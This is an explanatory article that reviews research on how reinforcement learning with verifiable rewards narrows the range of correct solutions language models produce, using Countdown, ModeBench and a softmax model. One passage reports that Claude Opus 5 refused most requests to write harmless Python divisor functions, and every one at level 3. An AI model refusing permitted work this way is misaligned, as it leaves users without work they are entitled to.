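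The study's strongest result is that coverage fell even on problems the model still solved, which forgetting the harder problems cannot explain. The model solved 91 of the 150 problems at least once at step 50 but only 58 at step 275, all of them among the earlier 91. On these 58 problems, coverage fell from 56.4 to 28.6 per cent while pass@1 rose from 11.7 to 73.7. The late model found half as much of the solution set with six times as many correct samples, so its correct answers must have become much less varied.

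The fall also appears under looser equivalence rules. Zhou and Li grouped the solutions in six coarser ways, for example by operator or by which two numbers the expression combines first, and the share of groups that the model reached fell by 53 to 68 per cent.

Individual solutions disappeared gradually. Of the solutions found at step 50, 72 per cent reappeared at step 75, 48 per cent at step 150 and 31 per cent at step 275. Even an unchanged model would miss some of them in a new sample, because a solution it gives on average once in 320 attempts has a 37 per cent chance of not appearing in the next 320. On all but one of the 58 problems, the model kept at least one of its earlier solutions.

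The 33 problems that the model no longer solved are harder to interpret. Zhou and Li found no correct answer to any of them in up to 2,048 samples each, but found one for each of 33 comparison problems within 64 samples. However, the late model gave no readable answer to any of the 33 lost problems. Across all 150 problems, it gave a readable answer in 29.0 per cent of samples and a correct one in 28.5 per cent, so nearly all its readable answers were correct. Responses could run to 1,024 tokens in training but only 256 in the test, so the limit may have cut the model off while it was still searching. Zhou and Li rescored their samples under fixed limits, but we can't tell from samples that stop at 256 tokens what longer responses would have contained.

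This problem does not affect the GRPO run, where training and test both allowed 1,024 tokens. In that run, pass@1 rose 3.5-fold and coverage fell by 43 per cent. On a separate set of 300 problems with 64 samples each, coverage stayed between 36 and 39 per cent up to step 100, dropped to 28 per cent by step 200, and then changed little.

Schmid noticed that the model's reasoning changed over the same period. Around step 100 it reasoned in words, but by step 200 it had started to list combinations of the numbers until one worked. In one of his examples, the model has to make 78 from 39, 16 and 55. It tries 55 + 39 − 16, miscalculates it as 68, and two lines later accepts 55 − 16 + 39. These are different solutions under Zhou and Li's rule, so the arithmetic error changed which solution the model returned. philschmid's *Model Card for qwen-2.5-3b-r1-countdown a mini R1 experiments*, the download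 page for the same model, has another example, in which the model tries nine combinations of 37, 15, 4 and 13. The first four begin with 37.

A model that lists combinations in a fixed order and stops at the first success will keep returning the same solution. That could explain much of the narrowing, though this is a conjecture. It is consistent with Zhou and Li's measurements, in which the entropy of the first operation in the GRPO model's reasoning fell from 2.23 to 0.08, equivalent to going from about nine equally common first operations to barely more than one.

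### Other Countdown runs

d'Aliberti and colleagues, who include Countdown among five kinds of problem, found fewer distinct solutions after RLVR in 14 of 15 comparisons with Qwen2.5-3B. A smaller piece of evidence comes from student coursework at Stanford. Yang and Hansen, in *Diversity-Aware RLOO for Pass@k Reasoning in Countdown*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B on examples and then trained it with RLOO, an algorithm that compares each attempt's reward with the average of the other attempts in its group. They also evaluated a preference-tuned version of the model. They used 50 problems, 16 samples per problem at temperature 1, and one training run per method.

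| Model | Correct samples out of 16 | Distinct solutions | Repeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| After supervised fine-tuning | 4.50 | 1.40 | 3.10 |
| After preference tuning | 4.32 | 1.72 | 2.60 |
| After RLOO | 8.80 | 1.54 | 7.26 |

The number of distinct solutions did not fall, although Yang and Hansen describe this as collapse. RLOO almost doubled the number of correct samples, but nearly all the additional ones were repeats. The repeats alone do not prove that the model became narrower, because some of these problems may have only one or two solutions. A comparison with the preference-tuned model is better evidence, since that model found slightly more distinct solutions with half as many correct samples. But RLOO did not start from that model, and differences this small could be chance with 50 problems. Yang and Hansen raised the count of distinct solutions to 1.98 by adding a reward for variety.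 *SetPO* (2026), which also trains for variety, increased the number of Countdown problems with at least two correct solutions from 351 to 415.

A model can learn new kinds of solution during RL even if it gives fewer solutions per problem. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) used GRPO to train Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on Countdown. They replaced the numbers in each answer with letters, so that 8 + (2 × 9) ÷ 3 becomes the pattern A × B ÷ C + D. During training, a 1.5-billion-parameter model learned to use most of the possible patterns for five numbers, although it trained only on problems with three and four numbers. It also learned patterns that Park and colleagues had removed from the training problems.

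But they count a pattern as covered if it appears on any problem in the test set. A model that only ever gives one solution to each problem could still cover every pattern, as long as it uses different patterns on different problems. Their result is therefore compatible with a fall in the number of distinct solutions per problem.

Park and colleagues also note that the usual way of generating Countdown problems makes multiplication and division about a tenth as likely as addition and subtraction. This may help explain which solutions survive training. Zhou and Li compared the PPO checkpoints at points in the text where an operator comes next, and found that the combined probability of multiplication and division fell from 10.0 per cent at step 50 to 2.6 per cent at step 275. If most training problems can be solved with addition and subtraction, a model that tries those first will usually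 get its reward without trying anything else.

### Starting a solution and finishing it

Zhou and Li sort solutions by their first number and operator, which they call the entrance. With the numbers 4, 5, 7 and 9 and the target 24, both 4 × 7 − 9 + 5 and 4 × 9 − 7 − 5 have the entrance "4 ×". The 150 problems have 379 entrances that can lead to a solution, about 2.5 per problem. For a problem *x* and an entrance *b*, the probability of solving *x* through *b* is

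$$P(\text{solve through } b \mid x) = P(\text{start with } b \mid x) \times P(\text{finish correctly} \mid x, b).$$

Zhou and Li use "access" for how often a model starts with a given step, and "execution" for how often it then finishes correctly. Suppose a model starts with "4 ×" in 20 per cent of its attempts and finishes 30 per cent of those correctly, so that it solves the problem this way 6 per cent of the time. If training cuts access to 1 per cent but raises execution to 60 per cent, the figure drops to 0.6 per cent, a tenth of what it was, although the model is twice as good at finishing these solutions. Zhou and Li argue that RLVR does something like this through a feedback loop, in which a model gets little reward from first steps it rarely tries and so tries them even less.

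The first test measures how likely each checkpoint is to write a given correct solution. A program writes out the solution, and the model assigns a probability to each token in turn. The test compared steps 25 and 275 of the PPO run on 1,530 solutions, splitting each text at the first operator. Between those steps, tokens before the operator lost an average of 4.50 nats of log-probability, which makes them about 90 times less likely. Tokens after it lost 0.28 nats, a factor of 1.3. The GRPO run had a similar pattern, with losses of 8.08 and 0.71 nats.

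Zhou and Li emphasise the ratio per token, which is 16 for PPO and 11 for GRPO. This ratio exaggerates the contrast because the part before the first operator is only about two tokens long, while the part after it is about eleven. In the PPO run, the total losses are 8.5 nats before the operator and 3.1 after it, a ratio of less than three. Even so, nearly three quarters of the change comes before the first operator.

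It is less clear that all of this comes from the choice of first number. The largest loss falls on that number, but even at step 25 its token had an average log-probability of −8.6 nats, or roughly one chance in 5,000. A model choosing evenly among four numbers would give each about −1.4. Something else, perhaps the program's wording, must already have made the text unlikely, and the model may have moved further from that wording as its own style became more fixed.

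### What a supplied beginning proves

In the second test, Zhou and Li give the model the entrance. They restate the problem, add a line such as "Let me try: 4 *", and count how often the model finishes with a valid solution through that entrance. They test up to two entrances per problem and sample 8 to 16 continuations for each.

| Text supplied after the problem | Valid solutions through the chosen entrance, step 50 | Step 275 |
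|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.9% | 1.8% |
| First number and operator | 11.3% | 21.2% |
| First calculation with its result | 10.2% | 27.6% |

At step 275, giving the model a number and an operator to start from raises its success rate from 1.8 to 21.2 per cent. Random arithmetic from the same start would reach the target about 7.0 per cent of the time, so chance alone does not explain the model's success. In a similar test, giving the model only the first number had no effect, and neither did giving it a generic plan.

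At step 50, when the model was at its most varied, the same hint raised success from 0.9 to 11.3 per cent, also about a twelvefold increase, so the size of the jump is not evidence of narrowing. A model given an entrance is bound to use it more often than one that has to choose. The test's format also partly explains the low starting figure. Without a hint, the late model found any valid solution in only 6.0 per cent of these continuations, against 28.5 per cent in normal sampling. In the GRPO run, the hint raised success through the chosen entrance from 10.4 to 18.8 per cent but lowered the success rate across all routes from 43.4 to 35.4 per cent.

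Success also depends heavily on how much work the hint leaves. In a three-number problem, the model only has to place two more numbers and choose one more operator. On 82 four-number problems, the late model succeeded in 4.9 per cent of attempts after the hint, against 1.3 per cent by chance.

Better evidence for lost access comes from 28 entrances that the model used in at least 5 per cent of attempts at step 50 but in none of 320 samples at step 275. When Zhou and Li supplied these entrances, the model finished correctly 47.5 per cent of the time at step 50 and 52.9 per cent at step 275. The interval for the later figure is wide, from 35 to 70 per cent, but the model could clearly still finish these solutions. This does not hold for every missing entrance. In a larger set of 276 unused entrances, the late model finished correctly only 8.7 per cent of the time.

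They also inserted entrances into the late model's own failed attempts at the 33 lost problems. Given a workable entrance, the model reached a valid solution through it 17.6 per cent of the time, against a chance level of 4.4 per cent. In the control condition, where the model continued from the failed attempt with no entrance supplied, 11.7 per cent of continuations still ended in a valid solution, although 2,048 fresh samples per problem had produced none. On some of these problems, the model may therefore have needed room for another attempt more than a hint about where to start.

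The tests indicate that the late model can still finish many solutions that it no longer starts, and that it finishes them at least as well as before. Across 359 entrances tested at both checkpoints, the success rate after a hint rose by 10.7 points. This finding is narrower than Zhou and Li's claim that the model loses solutions at the entrance and not in the arithmetic that follows, because the tests do not establish how much of the fall in coverage comes from access. Zhou and Li attribute 34.5 per cent of the change in the probability of solving a problem to access and 65.5 per cent to execution, but that calculation concerns the gain in accuracy, and they have no equivalent for the lost solutions.

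### Attempts to recover the lost solutions

If the late model can still finish other solutions, it should be possible to recover some of them without retraining. Zhou and Li tried several methods on the final PPO checkpoint. They chose the settings on 50 problems and tested them on the other 100, with 64 samples per problem.

| Method | pass@1 | Solution coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Step 275, unchanged | 27.8% | 11.1% |
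| Prompt asks for a different method | 28.2% | 12.5% |
| Forced change of first operator | 28.6% | 10.4% |
| Temperature raised from 0.7 to 1.0 | 26.4% | 12.7% |
| Step-50 token scores mixed in during reasoning | 27.7% | 12.4% |
| Layers 20–28 set halfway between steps 50 and 275 | 30.5% | 15.2% |
| Half of the samples from step 50, half from step 275 | 16.1% | 21.1% |

Asking for a different method and raising the temperature recovered little coverage. The most successful change to the model itself was layer interpolation, in which Zhou and Li set every parameter in nine of the model's layers to the midpoint of its values at training steps 50 and 275. Coverage rose by 4.1 points, or 37 per cent, and accuracy did not fall. Splitting the samples between the two checkpoints produced the largest gain in coverage, 10.0 points, but it cut pass@1 by more than a third because half of the samples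 came from a much less accurate model.

Zhou and Li take these results as support for their account, because the methods that act on early reasoning do better than superficial ones. The figures only partly support this. Mixing in the step-50 scores during reasoning, which they count as a success, raised coverage by 1.3 points, while the prompt, which they count as a failure, raised it by 1.4. Layer interpolation worked, but it changes how the model processes every token, not just the first few. On the GRPO run, mixing in earlier scores only when the model wrote its final answer raised coverage of entrances by 3.0 points, although the same method had no effect in the PPO run.

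A more direct method divides the attempts evenly among the workable entrances. Zhou and Li took up to three of the model's failed attempts at each problem, added one workable entrance at a time to the end of each, and sampled 16 continuations per entrance. With the same number of tokens as ordinary sampling, this raised coverage by 7.7 points at step 275 and made no difference at step 50. The result fits the access account well, but the method is not much use in practice because it relies on a program to identify beforehand which entrances lead to a solution.

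### Training on several solutions per problem

Zhou and Li also tested whether a model can learn Countdown without narrowing. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, the model Schmid's run started from, on worked solutions written by a program. The training set had 8,000 problems with up to one, two, four or eight solutions each, chosen to have different entrances where possible. They aimed for checkpoints as accurate as the final GRPO model, but none of the fine-tuned models reached that accuracy.

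| Training | pass@1 | pass@256 | Solution coverage at 320 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, step 25 | 12.1% | 75.0% | 46.7% |
| GRPO, step 450 | 42.9% | 62.1% | 26.8% |
| Fine-tuning, 1 solution per problem | 12.0% | 85.6% | 47.1% |
| Fine-tuning, 2 solutions | 22.1% | 89.3% | 55.1% |
| Fine-tuning, 4 solutions | 33.3% | 91.6% | 70.9% |
| Fine-tuning, 8 solutions | 29.3% | 90.3% | 76.6% |

Fine-tuning on one solution per problem produced almost the same accuracy and coverage as 25 steps of GRPO. More GRPO steps raised accuracy but reduced coverage, while fine-tuning on more solutions per problem raised both. The fine-tuned models' lower accuracy cannot explain their higher coverage, because fewer correct samples should reduce coverage.

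Part of the rise from 47.1 to 76.6 per cent comes from better accuracy, which more than doubled between one and eight solutions. The difference between four and eight solutions is uncertain because their intervals overlap and another version with four solutions reached 77.9 per cent. The comparison also favours fine-tuning because a program can write out several correct solutions to every training problem, which is rarely possible elsewhere. Still, the comparison shows that a model of this size can become much more accurate at Countdown without losing variety.

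That variety may not survive later RL. Zhou and Li trained the four-solution model with GRPO for another 500 steps, and the entropy of its responses fell to an average of 0.085 nats over the last 100 steps, which means the model had become very sure of each next token. This suggests that the narrowing returned, but they don't report solution coverage for this run, which would measure it directly.

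### First steps in ordinary mathematics

Ordinary mathematics problems do not come with a complete list of solutions, so Zhou and Li used entropy to measure how varied the first calculations were. They averaged it over six sets of problems, including GSM8K and MATH500, with 64 samples per problem. This entropy is a proxy for the variety of solutions, since most of the problems have one correct answer and two different first calculations may belong to essentially the same method.

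| Model with about 7 billion parameters | pass@1 | Entropy of first calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 base model | 37.9% | 1.06 |
| The same model after RLVR (SimpleRL) | 51.0% | 0.74 |
| OLMo 3 after SFT | 44.7% | 1.19 |
| OLMo 3 after DPO | 50.8% | 1.27 |
| OLMo 3 after RLVR | 61.3% | 1.14 |

SimpleRL, which applies RLVR directly to the Qwen base model, reduces the entropy by 30 per cent, and by 41 per cent in a 14-billion-parameter version. Some of this drop could be an improvement, since a model that makes fewer bad starts also has lower entropy. But on GSM8K, entropy falls even more among correct responses alone, from 0.89 to 0.29 for the smaller model.

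In OLMo 3, by contrast, the entropy stays roughly stable across stages while accuracy rises by almost 17 points. One GSM8K problem illustrates the difference. It gives the number of cookies a baker has now and asks how many he baked last year. One can work backwards from that number or set up an equation. The Qwen base model worked backwards in 10 of its 59 correct responses, and the SimpleRL model in none of its 64. OLMo 3 worked backwards once after SFT, eight times after DPO and six times after RLVR.

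Zhou and Li conclude that training in stages can preserve variety. They may be right, but OLMo 3 and SimpleRL also differ in their pretraining, training problems and RL details, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the stages. The OLMo 3 base model was also not measured, and fine-tuning may already have narrowed it before RLVR began. Training in stages does not always preserve variety, since Schmid's Countdown run also started from an instruction-tuned model and still lost 43 per cent of its solution coverage.

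## ModeBench: five kinds of problem before and after training

Correct answers to a Countdown problem all reach the same number and differ only in the arithmetic. D'Aliberti and colleagues built ModeBench to find out whether RLVR also narrows other kinds of answer. The benchmark has five kinds of problem: graph colouring, Countdown, short Python functions, algebra and meal planning. Each kind has five difficulty levels, with 384 training and 128 test problems per level. They compared three small open models before and after RLVR, and gave problems from the first three levels to seven large models that companies offer online.

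### Five kinds of problem

| Task | What the checker accepts | What makes two solutions different | Known solutions per problem, level 1 (range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph colouring | Colours for the missing vertices, without a clash | The colours | 6.3 (4–12) |
| PantryPlan (meals) | A choice of ingredients that can make a suitable meal | The set of ingredients | 18.2 (8–40) |
| Countdown | An expression that uses each number once and reaches the target | The steps of the calculation | 4.5 (2–8) |
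| MathIR (algebra) | A sequence of operations that isolates *x* | The equations along the way | 5 (always 5) |
| Python | A function that returns a divisor for each of four numbers | The four divisors | 229 (16–1,512) |

For graph colouring and PantryPlan, the count is the number of different answers. In one colouring problem, the graph has six vertices and the edges 1–2, 1–3, 3–5, 3–6, 4–6 and 5–6. The prompt gives vertices 1 and 6 colour 2 and vertex 4 colour 1, and the model has to colour vertices 2, 3 and 5. All three have a neighbour with colour 2, so each must take colour 1 or 3. Vertices 3 and 5 are neighbours, so they must differ. That leaves four solutions, written as the colours of vertices 2, 3 and 5 in order: 113, 131, 313 and 331.

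In one PantryPlan problem, the model must make a high-fibre snack from two to four of six ingredients: almonds, banana, carrots, tomatoes, orange and sunflower seeds. The model returns six binary digits, one per ingredient, and a program looks for quantities that satisfy limits on weight, energy, protein, fibre and sodium. No valid snack includes carrots, because the smallest allowed portion contains too much sodium. The snack needs almonds or sunflower seeds for protein, but the smallest portions of both together contain too much energy. A valid snack therefore has exactly one of those two and at least one of banana, tomatoes and orange, which makes 2 × 7 = 14 solutions. Changing only the quantities does not make a new solution.

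In Countdown and MathIR, the distinct solutions are different routes to one answer. In Countdown, the numbers 3, 6 and 9 can make 18 by eight routes under the ModeBench rule. Three are sums that differ in which pair is added first, such as (3 + 6) + 9 and 3 + (6 + 9). The other five involve division, such as (6 × 9) ÷ 3 and (6 ÷ 3) × 9. In MathIR, the model chooses up to four operations from a menu, and a program applies each one to both sides of an equation. For *x*/2 − 9 = −1, one route to *x* = 16 adds 9 and then doubles, passing through *x*/2 = 8. Another doubles first and then adds 18, passing through *x* − 18 = −2.

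In the Python problems, functions count as different solutions if they return different values. For the inputs 18, 82, 91 and 93, a function could return 2 for even numbers, 7 for 91 and 3 for anything else, which gives the divisors 2, 2, 7 and 3. A function that returned half of each even number instead would give 9, 41, 7 and 3, so it would count as a different solution.

Losing variety matters more in some tasks than in others. Someone who only wants the value of *x* doesn't need a second way to get 16, but someone who has run out of almonds needs a snack without them.

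The prompts for all five tasks ask for only the answer, whereas in most RLVR on reasoning models, including Schmid's Countdown run, the model writes out its reasoning first. The narrowing in Schmid's run might come from the model writing its search in a fixed order, but that can hardly explain any narrowing here.

d'Aliberti and colleagues also regraded some of their results under looser equivalence rules. For Countdown they ignored the grouping of additions and multiplications, and for graph colouring they merged solutions that differ only in the names of the colours. MathIR and PantryPlan kept their original rules. The regrading affected Python most, as described earlier. The regraded figures for Python compare training methods with each other, so they do not establish how much of the fall from before to after training would survive a looser rule.

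Under the looser graph rule, a renaming must leave the colours in the prompt unchanged, which limits how many solutions can be merged. In the example above, the prompt uses colours 1 and 2, so colour 3 has no other colour to swap with and all four solutions remain distinct. *Generative Recursive Reasoning* (2026) uses a broader rule for its graph-colouring problems, which have no colours fixed in advance. It relabels the colours in order of first appearance, so any two colourings that differ only in colour names count as one solution.

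### Before and after training

The three models were Qwen2.5-0.5B, Falcon3-1B and Qwen2.5-3B. d'Aliberti and colleagues trained each on one task at a time, with 16 attempts per problem and eight passes through the training problems. They generally repeated each run with five random seeds. They used three algorithms: GRPO, Dr. GRPO and MaxRL, which gives correct attempts more weight when they are rare. Under MaxRL, a correct attempt gets a score of 15 if it is the only one in its group of 16, and a score of 1 if it is one of eight. In all three algorithms, the score doesn't depend on which correct solution an attempt contains. For the tests, they drew 32 samples per problem at temperature 1, without top-p truncation.

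Qwen2.5-3B's PCMD, the probability that two correct samples differ, fell after training in 14 of 15 comparisons (three algorithms on five tasks). The largest change was in Python. Before training, the model solved 73 of the 128 test problems in more than one way, and after Dr. GRPO it did so on as few as 22. Unlike PCMD, that count also depends on accuracy.

The other models also produced a narrower range of solutions after training. Averaged over the tasks where both measurements were possible, PCMD fell by about 99 per cent in the smallest model and by 51 to 65 per cent in the two larger ones, under both GRPO and Dr. GRPO. The number of solutions beyond the first in eight samples fell by 98 to 99 per cent in the smallest model and by 42 to 72 per cent in the larger ones. The total number of distinct solutions sometimes rose, because the models solved more problems at least once.

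These averages can cover different problems before and after training. d'Aliberti and colleagues therefore drew 64 new samples per problem for graph colouring and PantryPlan, and compared the models only on problems with at least two correct samples both before and after training. Dr. GRPO lowered PCMD for all three models on both tasks, in all 30 comparisons by seed. This is the study's best evidence that RLVR narrowed the distribution of correct answers, at least on those two tasks.

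It is less clear what the models lost, because some of their initial variety may have come from guessing. A PantryPlan answer is six binary digits, so there are 64 possible answers. If 18 are valid, a random string passes the check 28 per cent of the time, and random guessing has a PCMD of 0.94. Qwen2.5-0.5B had a similar PCMD of 0.91 before training, and 0.00 after Dr. GRPO. Training may have taught it to settle on one string instead of guessing, rather than made it forget meals it knew how to plan. Guessing is a much less likely explanation for the variety in Python, because random text almost never makes a working function.

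Settling on one answer also reduces the number of problems a model solves over several attempts, because repeating a wrong answer doesn't help. Dr. GRPO made single attempts more accurate in all 15 combinations of model and task. But in two runs with the 0.5-billion-parameter model, the trained model solved only 33 per cent of graph problems and 53 per cent of PantryPlan problems within eight attempts. Eight random guesses would solve a graph problem with six valid colourings out of 27 about 87 per cent of the time, and a PantryPlan problem with 18 valid choices about 93 per cent of the time.

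More of the same training did not help. For Qwen2.5-0.5B, average PCMD was 0.004 after Dr. GRPO, 0.013 with twelve passes through the problems, and 0.008 with groups of 24 attempts.

The results were mixed when d'Aliberti and colleagues trained a larger model, Qwen2.5-7B, with MaxRL once on each of four tasks. In Countdown, the share of problems solved within eight attempts rose from 47 to 63 per cent, and PCMD ended at 0.001. In PantryPlan, the share fell from 88 to 76 per cent, but PCMD was still 0.38 at the end. The MathIR run broke down, and none of its 4,096 final samples was correct. One run per task is not enough to establish a trend with model size, but the results show that RLVR doesn't always reduce a model to a single solution.

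### Which models the training started from

Whether these results apply to base models depends on the starting checkpoints. d'Aliberti and colleagues sometimes call the starting model "the base model" but do not state whether it was a pretrained base model or an instruction-tuned one.

Several details suggest that the models are instruction-tuned. In the main text, the difficulty levels are based on the scores of "Qwen2.5-Instruct" models. The appendix describes the same procedure with names such as "Qwen2.5-0.5B", so the shorter name must mean the instruction-tuned version, at least there. The training prompts also use a chat format with a system message and no examples, although a base model can be given such a prompt too.

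The scores before training are also consistent with this. Qwen2.5-3B could already solve 73 Python problems in several ways, while Zhou and Li's Qwen2.5-3B base model rarely answered Countdown problems in a valid format. The two studies required answers in different formats, so this comparison is only suggestive.

If the starting models were instruction-tuned, the fall in PCMD measures only the effect of RLVR, and instruction tuning may already have removed or added variety. ModeBench is therefore good evidence that RLVR reduces the variety of solutions the starting model produces, but it does not establish that the base models covered more solutions than the trained ones.

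### Seven finished models

Each of the seven hosted models answered every test problem in the first three levels eight times, for a total of 107,520 responses. In the table, the shares of problems solved and the numbers of solutions exclude Python and ignore harmless formatting errors. PCMD uses strict grading and is an average over the 13 combinations of task and level for which every model had enough correct answers.

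| Model | Solved within eight attempts, level 1 | Level 3 | Distinct solutions in eight attempts, level 1 | Level 3 | PCMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 98.0% | 99.6% | 2.16 | 1.75 | 0.32 |
| Kimi K3 | 98.0% | 100.0% | 2.26 | 1.79 | 0.30 |
| GPT-5.4 | 97.7% | 99.4% | 2.00 | 1.62 | 0.26 |
| Grok 4.3 | 99.4% | 100.0% | 2.12 | 1.68 | 0.24 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.5% | 99.4% | 1.90 | 1.54 | 0.23 |
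| Claude Opus 4.8 | 98.4% | 99.8% | 1.70 | 1.56 | 0.22 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 97.9% | 99.8% | 1.42 | 1.35 | 0.14 |

These PCMD values correspond to between 1.17 and 1.47 effective solutions. The clearest example is GPT-5.6 Sol on level-3 graph colouring. All 1,024 of its responses were valid, but eight attempts at a problem produced only 1.16 distinct colourings on average, and 95 per cent of pairs of correct answers matched. If the model had chosen evenly among the valid colourings, about 19 per cent would have matched.

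d'Aliberti and colleagues get their figure of fewer than 1.5 effective solutions by averaging PCMD first and then converting the result, which gives a lower number than converting each problem separately and then averaging. For example, if one problem has a PCMD of 0 and another 0.75, converting the average gives 1.6 effective solutions, while converting each problem first gives 1 and 4, an average of 2.5. The average also hides differences between tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol had a PCMD of 0.53 on level-1 PantryPlan problems, or about 2.1 effective solutions, and exactly 0 on MathIR at levels 2 and 3.

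Near-perfect correctness also depends on excluding the Python problems. Claude Opus 5 refused 409 of 1,024 Python requests at level 1, all but three at level 2 and every one at level 3. When the researchers removed the system message and asked directly for an expression, it refused almost none and its accuracy rose to almost 100 per cent. The same change cut GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy at level 1 from 90 to 21 per cent, partly because it wrapped its answers in notation the checker does not accept.

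### Five hundred attempts

To test whether more attempts would find the missing solutions, d'Aliberti and colleagues sampled GPT-5.6 Sol 512 times on each of 480 problems, with 32 problems at each level of each task.

| Task | Distinct solutions in 512 attempts, levels 1 / 2 / 3 | Gain from the last 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Graph colouring | 2.53 / 2.63 / 1.72 | 0.14–0.27 |
| MathIR | 1.91 / 1.00 / 0.97 | Almost none at levels 2 and 3 |
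| Python | 3.75 / 1.44 / 1.34 | At most 0.07 at levels 2 and 3 |
| PantryPlan | Between 4.88 and 6.91 | 0.6–0.7 |

Each Python problem has about 222, 336 or 355 known solutions, depending on the level, and the model found under 2 per cent of them at level 1 and under 1 per cent at the other two. For MathIR and the harder Python problems, the curve of distinct solutions against attempts is nearly flat by the end. For PantryPlan, which has 16 to 17 known solutions per problem, the curve is still rising, so more attempts would find more. As with the missing Countdown solutions, a flat curve does not prove that the model cannot produce the rest.

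The wording of the prompt explains part of the result for MathIR. At levels 2 and 3, the standard prompt includes guidance on the order of operations, which could steer any model towards one route. When d'Aliberti and colleagues removed this guidance on 16 problems per level, the expected number of distinct solutions in eight correct answers from GPT-5.6 Sol rose by about 0.87 at both levels, nearly doubling from one. GPT-5.4 gained 0.79 at level 2 but only 0.20 at level 3, and the results for Grok 4.3 were inconclusive. The small models trained with RLVR still gave one route without the guidance, so the prompt was not restricting them.

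### Why the finished models do not settle the cause

The small models after RLVR and the large finished models both repeat themselves, but d'Aliberti and colleagues measured only the small ones before RLVR. The repetition in the large models may therefore come from RLVR or from any earlier stage of training.

Supervised fine-tuning is a plausible alternative cause. *Assessing Diversity Collapse in Reasoning* found that pass@k fell rapidly during supervised fine-tuning on reasoning tasks, while pass@1 improved. Later reinforcement learning did not restore the lost pass@k. The paper attributes the fall to models concentrating probability on one line of reasoning and one final answer. Pass@k measures problem coverage, so the result does not establish that models produced fewer distinct valid solutions per problem, but it does show that a model's outputs can become less diverse before reinforcement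 learning begins.

To separate the causes, a developer would have to run the same ModeBench prompts, with the same sampling settings, on the checkpoints from just before and just after RL. Comparing the hosted models cannot replace this, because the companies also use different default settings and implement reasoning differently.

### Difficulty and model size

All seven hosted models had lower PCMD at level 3 than at level 1, although DeepSeek V4 Pro and both Claude models were more varied at level 2 than at level 1. Harder problems may make models less varied, but the levels also differ in their sets of problems and in how much guidance the prompts contain, as the MathIR result illustrates.

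The difficulty levels are based on correctness. Level 2 uses larger problems, with four missing vertices or four Countdown numbers instead of three. For levels 3, 4 and 5, the researchers adjusted the problems until Qwen2.5 models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters scored about as well as the smallest model did on level 1. They did not adjust for variety, so nothing in the design would make PCMD fall as the level rises. Among the open models they tested without further training, accuracy generally fell at higher levels, while PCMD followed no consistent pattern.

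Larger or more accurate models are not reliably more varied either. The hosted models solved 99.1 per cent of problems in the first three levels with a mean PCMD of 0.23. The most varied model with fewer than 2 billion parameters solved 27.3 per cent and had a PCMD of 0.57. The gap in PCMD probably overstates the small model's ability to find different solutions, since some of its correct answers may be lucky guesses spread over the solution set.

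### Temperature, reasoning and pooling

A user cannot retrain a hosted model but can often change its settings. With reasoning switched off, d'Aliberti and colleagues raised the temperature of GPT-5.6 Sol from 0 to 2. The number of distinct solutions in eight attempts rose from 0.67 to 1.15, and the share of problems solved rose from 66 to 79 per cent. Excluding the first solution on each solved problem, the number of additional solutions rose from 0.02 to 0.35. Accuracy per attempt fell from 62 to 56 per cent, a modest loss relative to this gain.

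Raising the temperature failed on other models. Going from 1.0 to 1.5 made no clear difference to the variety of Grok 4.3's answers. At 1.5, Kimi K3 hit the token limit on 696 of 960 responses, and its accuracy fell from 97 to 21 per cent. After Dr. GRPO, the smallest Qwen model barely varied its graph colourings at any temperature, and it did no better on Countdown, MathIR or PantryPlan.

Switching off reasoning had less predictable effects. Five models answered the same 480 problems with medium reasoning and with none.

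| Model | Distinct solutions in eight attempts, with reasoning | Without | PCMD, with reasoning | Without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.62 | 0.99 | 0.23 | 0.15 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.85 | 1.18 | 0.26 | 0.22 |
| Grok 4.3 | 1.70 | 1.50 | 0.15 | 0.36 |
| Kimi K3 | 2.06 | 1.62 | 0.29 | 0.43 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.62 | 1.53 | 0.20 | 0.21 |

Without reasoning, all five models found fewer distinct solutions, mainly because they solved fewer problems. But the correct answers from Grok 4.3 and Kimi K3 became much more varied, while those from the two GPT models became less varied. Reasoning may lead some models to the same solution each time, even as it makes them more accurate. It cannot be the general cause of repetition, though, because GPT-5.6 Sol repeats itself more without it.

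Pooling answers from two models is more dependable than either setting. d'Aliberti and colleagues compared four answers from each of two models with eight answers from one. For all 21 pairs, the mixture contained 0.12 to 0.27 more distinct solutions per problem than the two models averaged alone. The gain remained when they compared equal numbers of correct answers, so it did not come from better accuracy. The models must therefore tend to produce different solutions on at least some problems. Pooling helps less if a user knows which model is more varied, because only 10 of the 21 mixtures contained more distinct solutions than that model alone.

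## Why equal rewards can favour one correct answer

A reward of 1 for every correct answer does not favour any correct answer over another. A model that always puts the maths exam in the morning and a model that gives all six timetables equally often both earn 1 per attempt. More generally, Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026) prove in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* that any policy that gives only correct answers earns the maximum reward, however it divides its outputs among them. The reward alone therefore cannot explain why models became less varied on Countdown and ModeBench. The leading explanation is that training raises the probability of common correct answers faster than that of rare ones.

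### A feedback loop

The simplest model of RLVR treats each complete answer to a problem as a single choice. Every answer *i* has its own adjustable number, a logit $z_i$, and a function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

Exact gradient ascent changes each logit in proportion to its effect on total accuracy *P*. Raising the logit of a correct answer takes probability from every other answer. What it takes from other correct answers leaves *P* unchanged, so only what it takes from wrong answers counts, and that amount is proportional to both $p_i$ and the share of wrong answers:

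$$\frac{dz_i}{dt} = \frac{\partial P}{\partial z_i} = p_i(1-P).$$

If the logits of two correct answers rose by the same amount, both probabilities would grow by the same factor and the odds between them would stay the same. But the logit of the more common answer rises faster, so the odds widen:

$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln\frac{p_1}{p_2} = (p_1-p_2)(1-P).$$

Policy A from the earlier example gives solution *a* with probability 0.30 and *b* with probability 0.10, so the logit of *a* initially rises three times as fast as that of *b*. The table shows how this policy changes during training, with all wrong answers treated as one action.

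| Accuracy | Probability of *a* | Probability of *b* | Odds | Training time (95% accuracy = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 30% | 10% | 3:1 | 0 |
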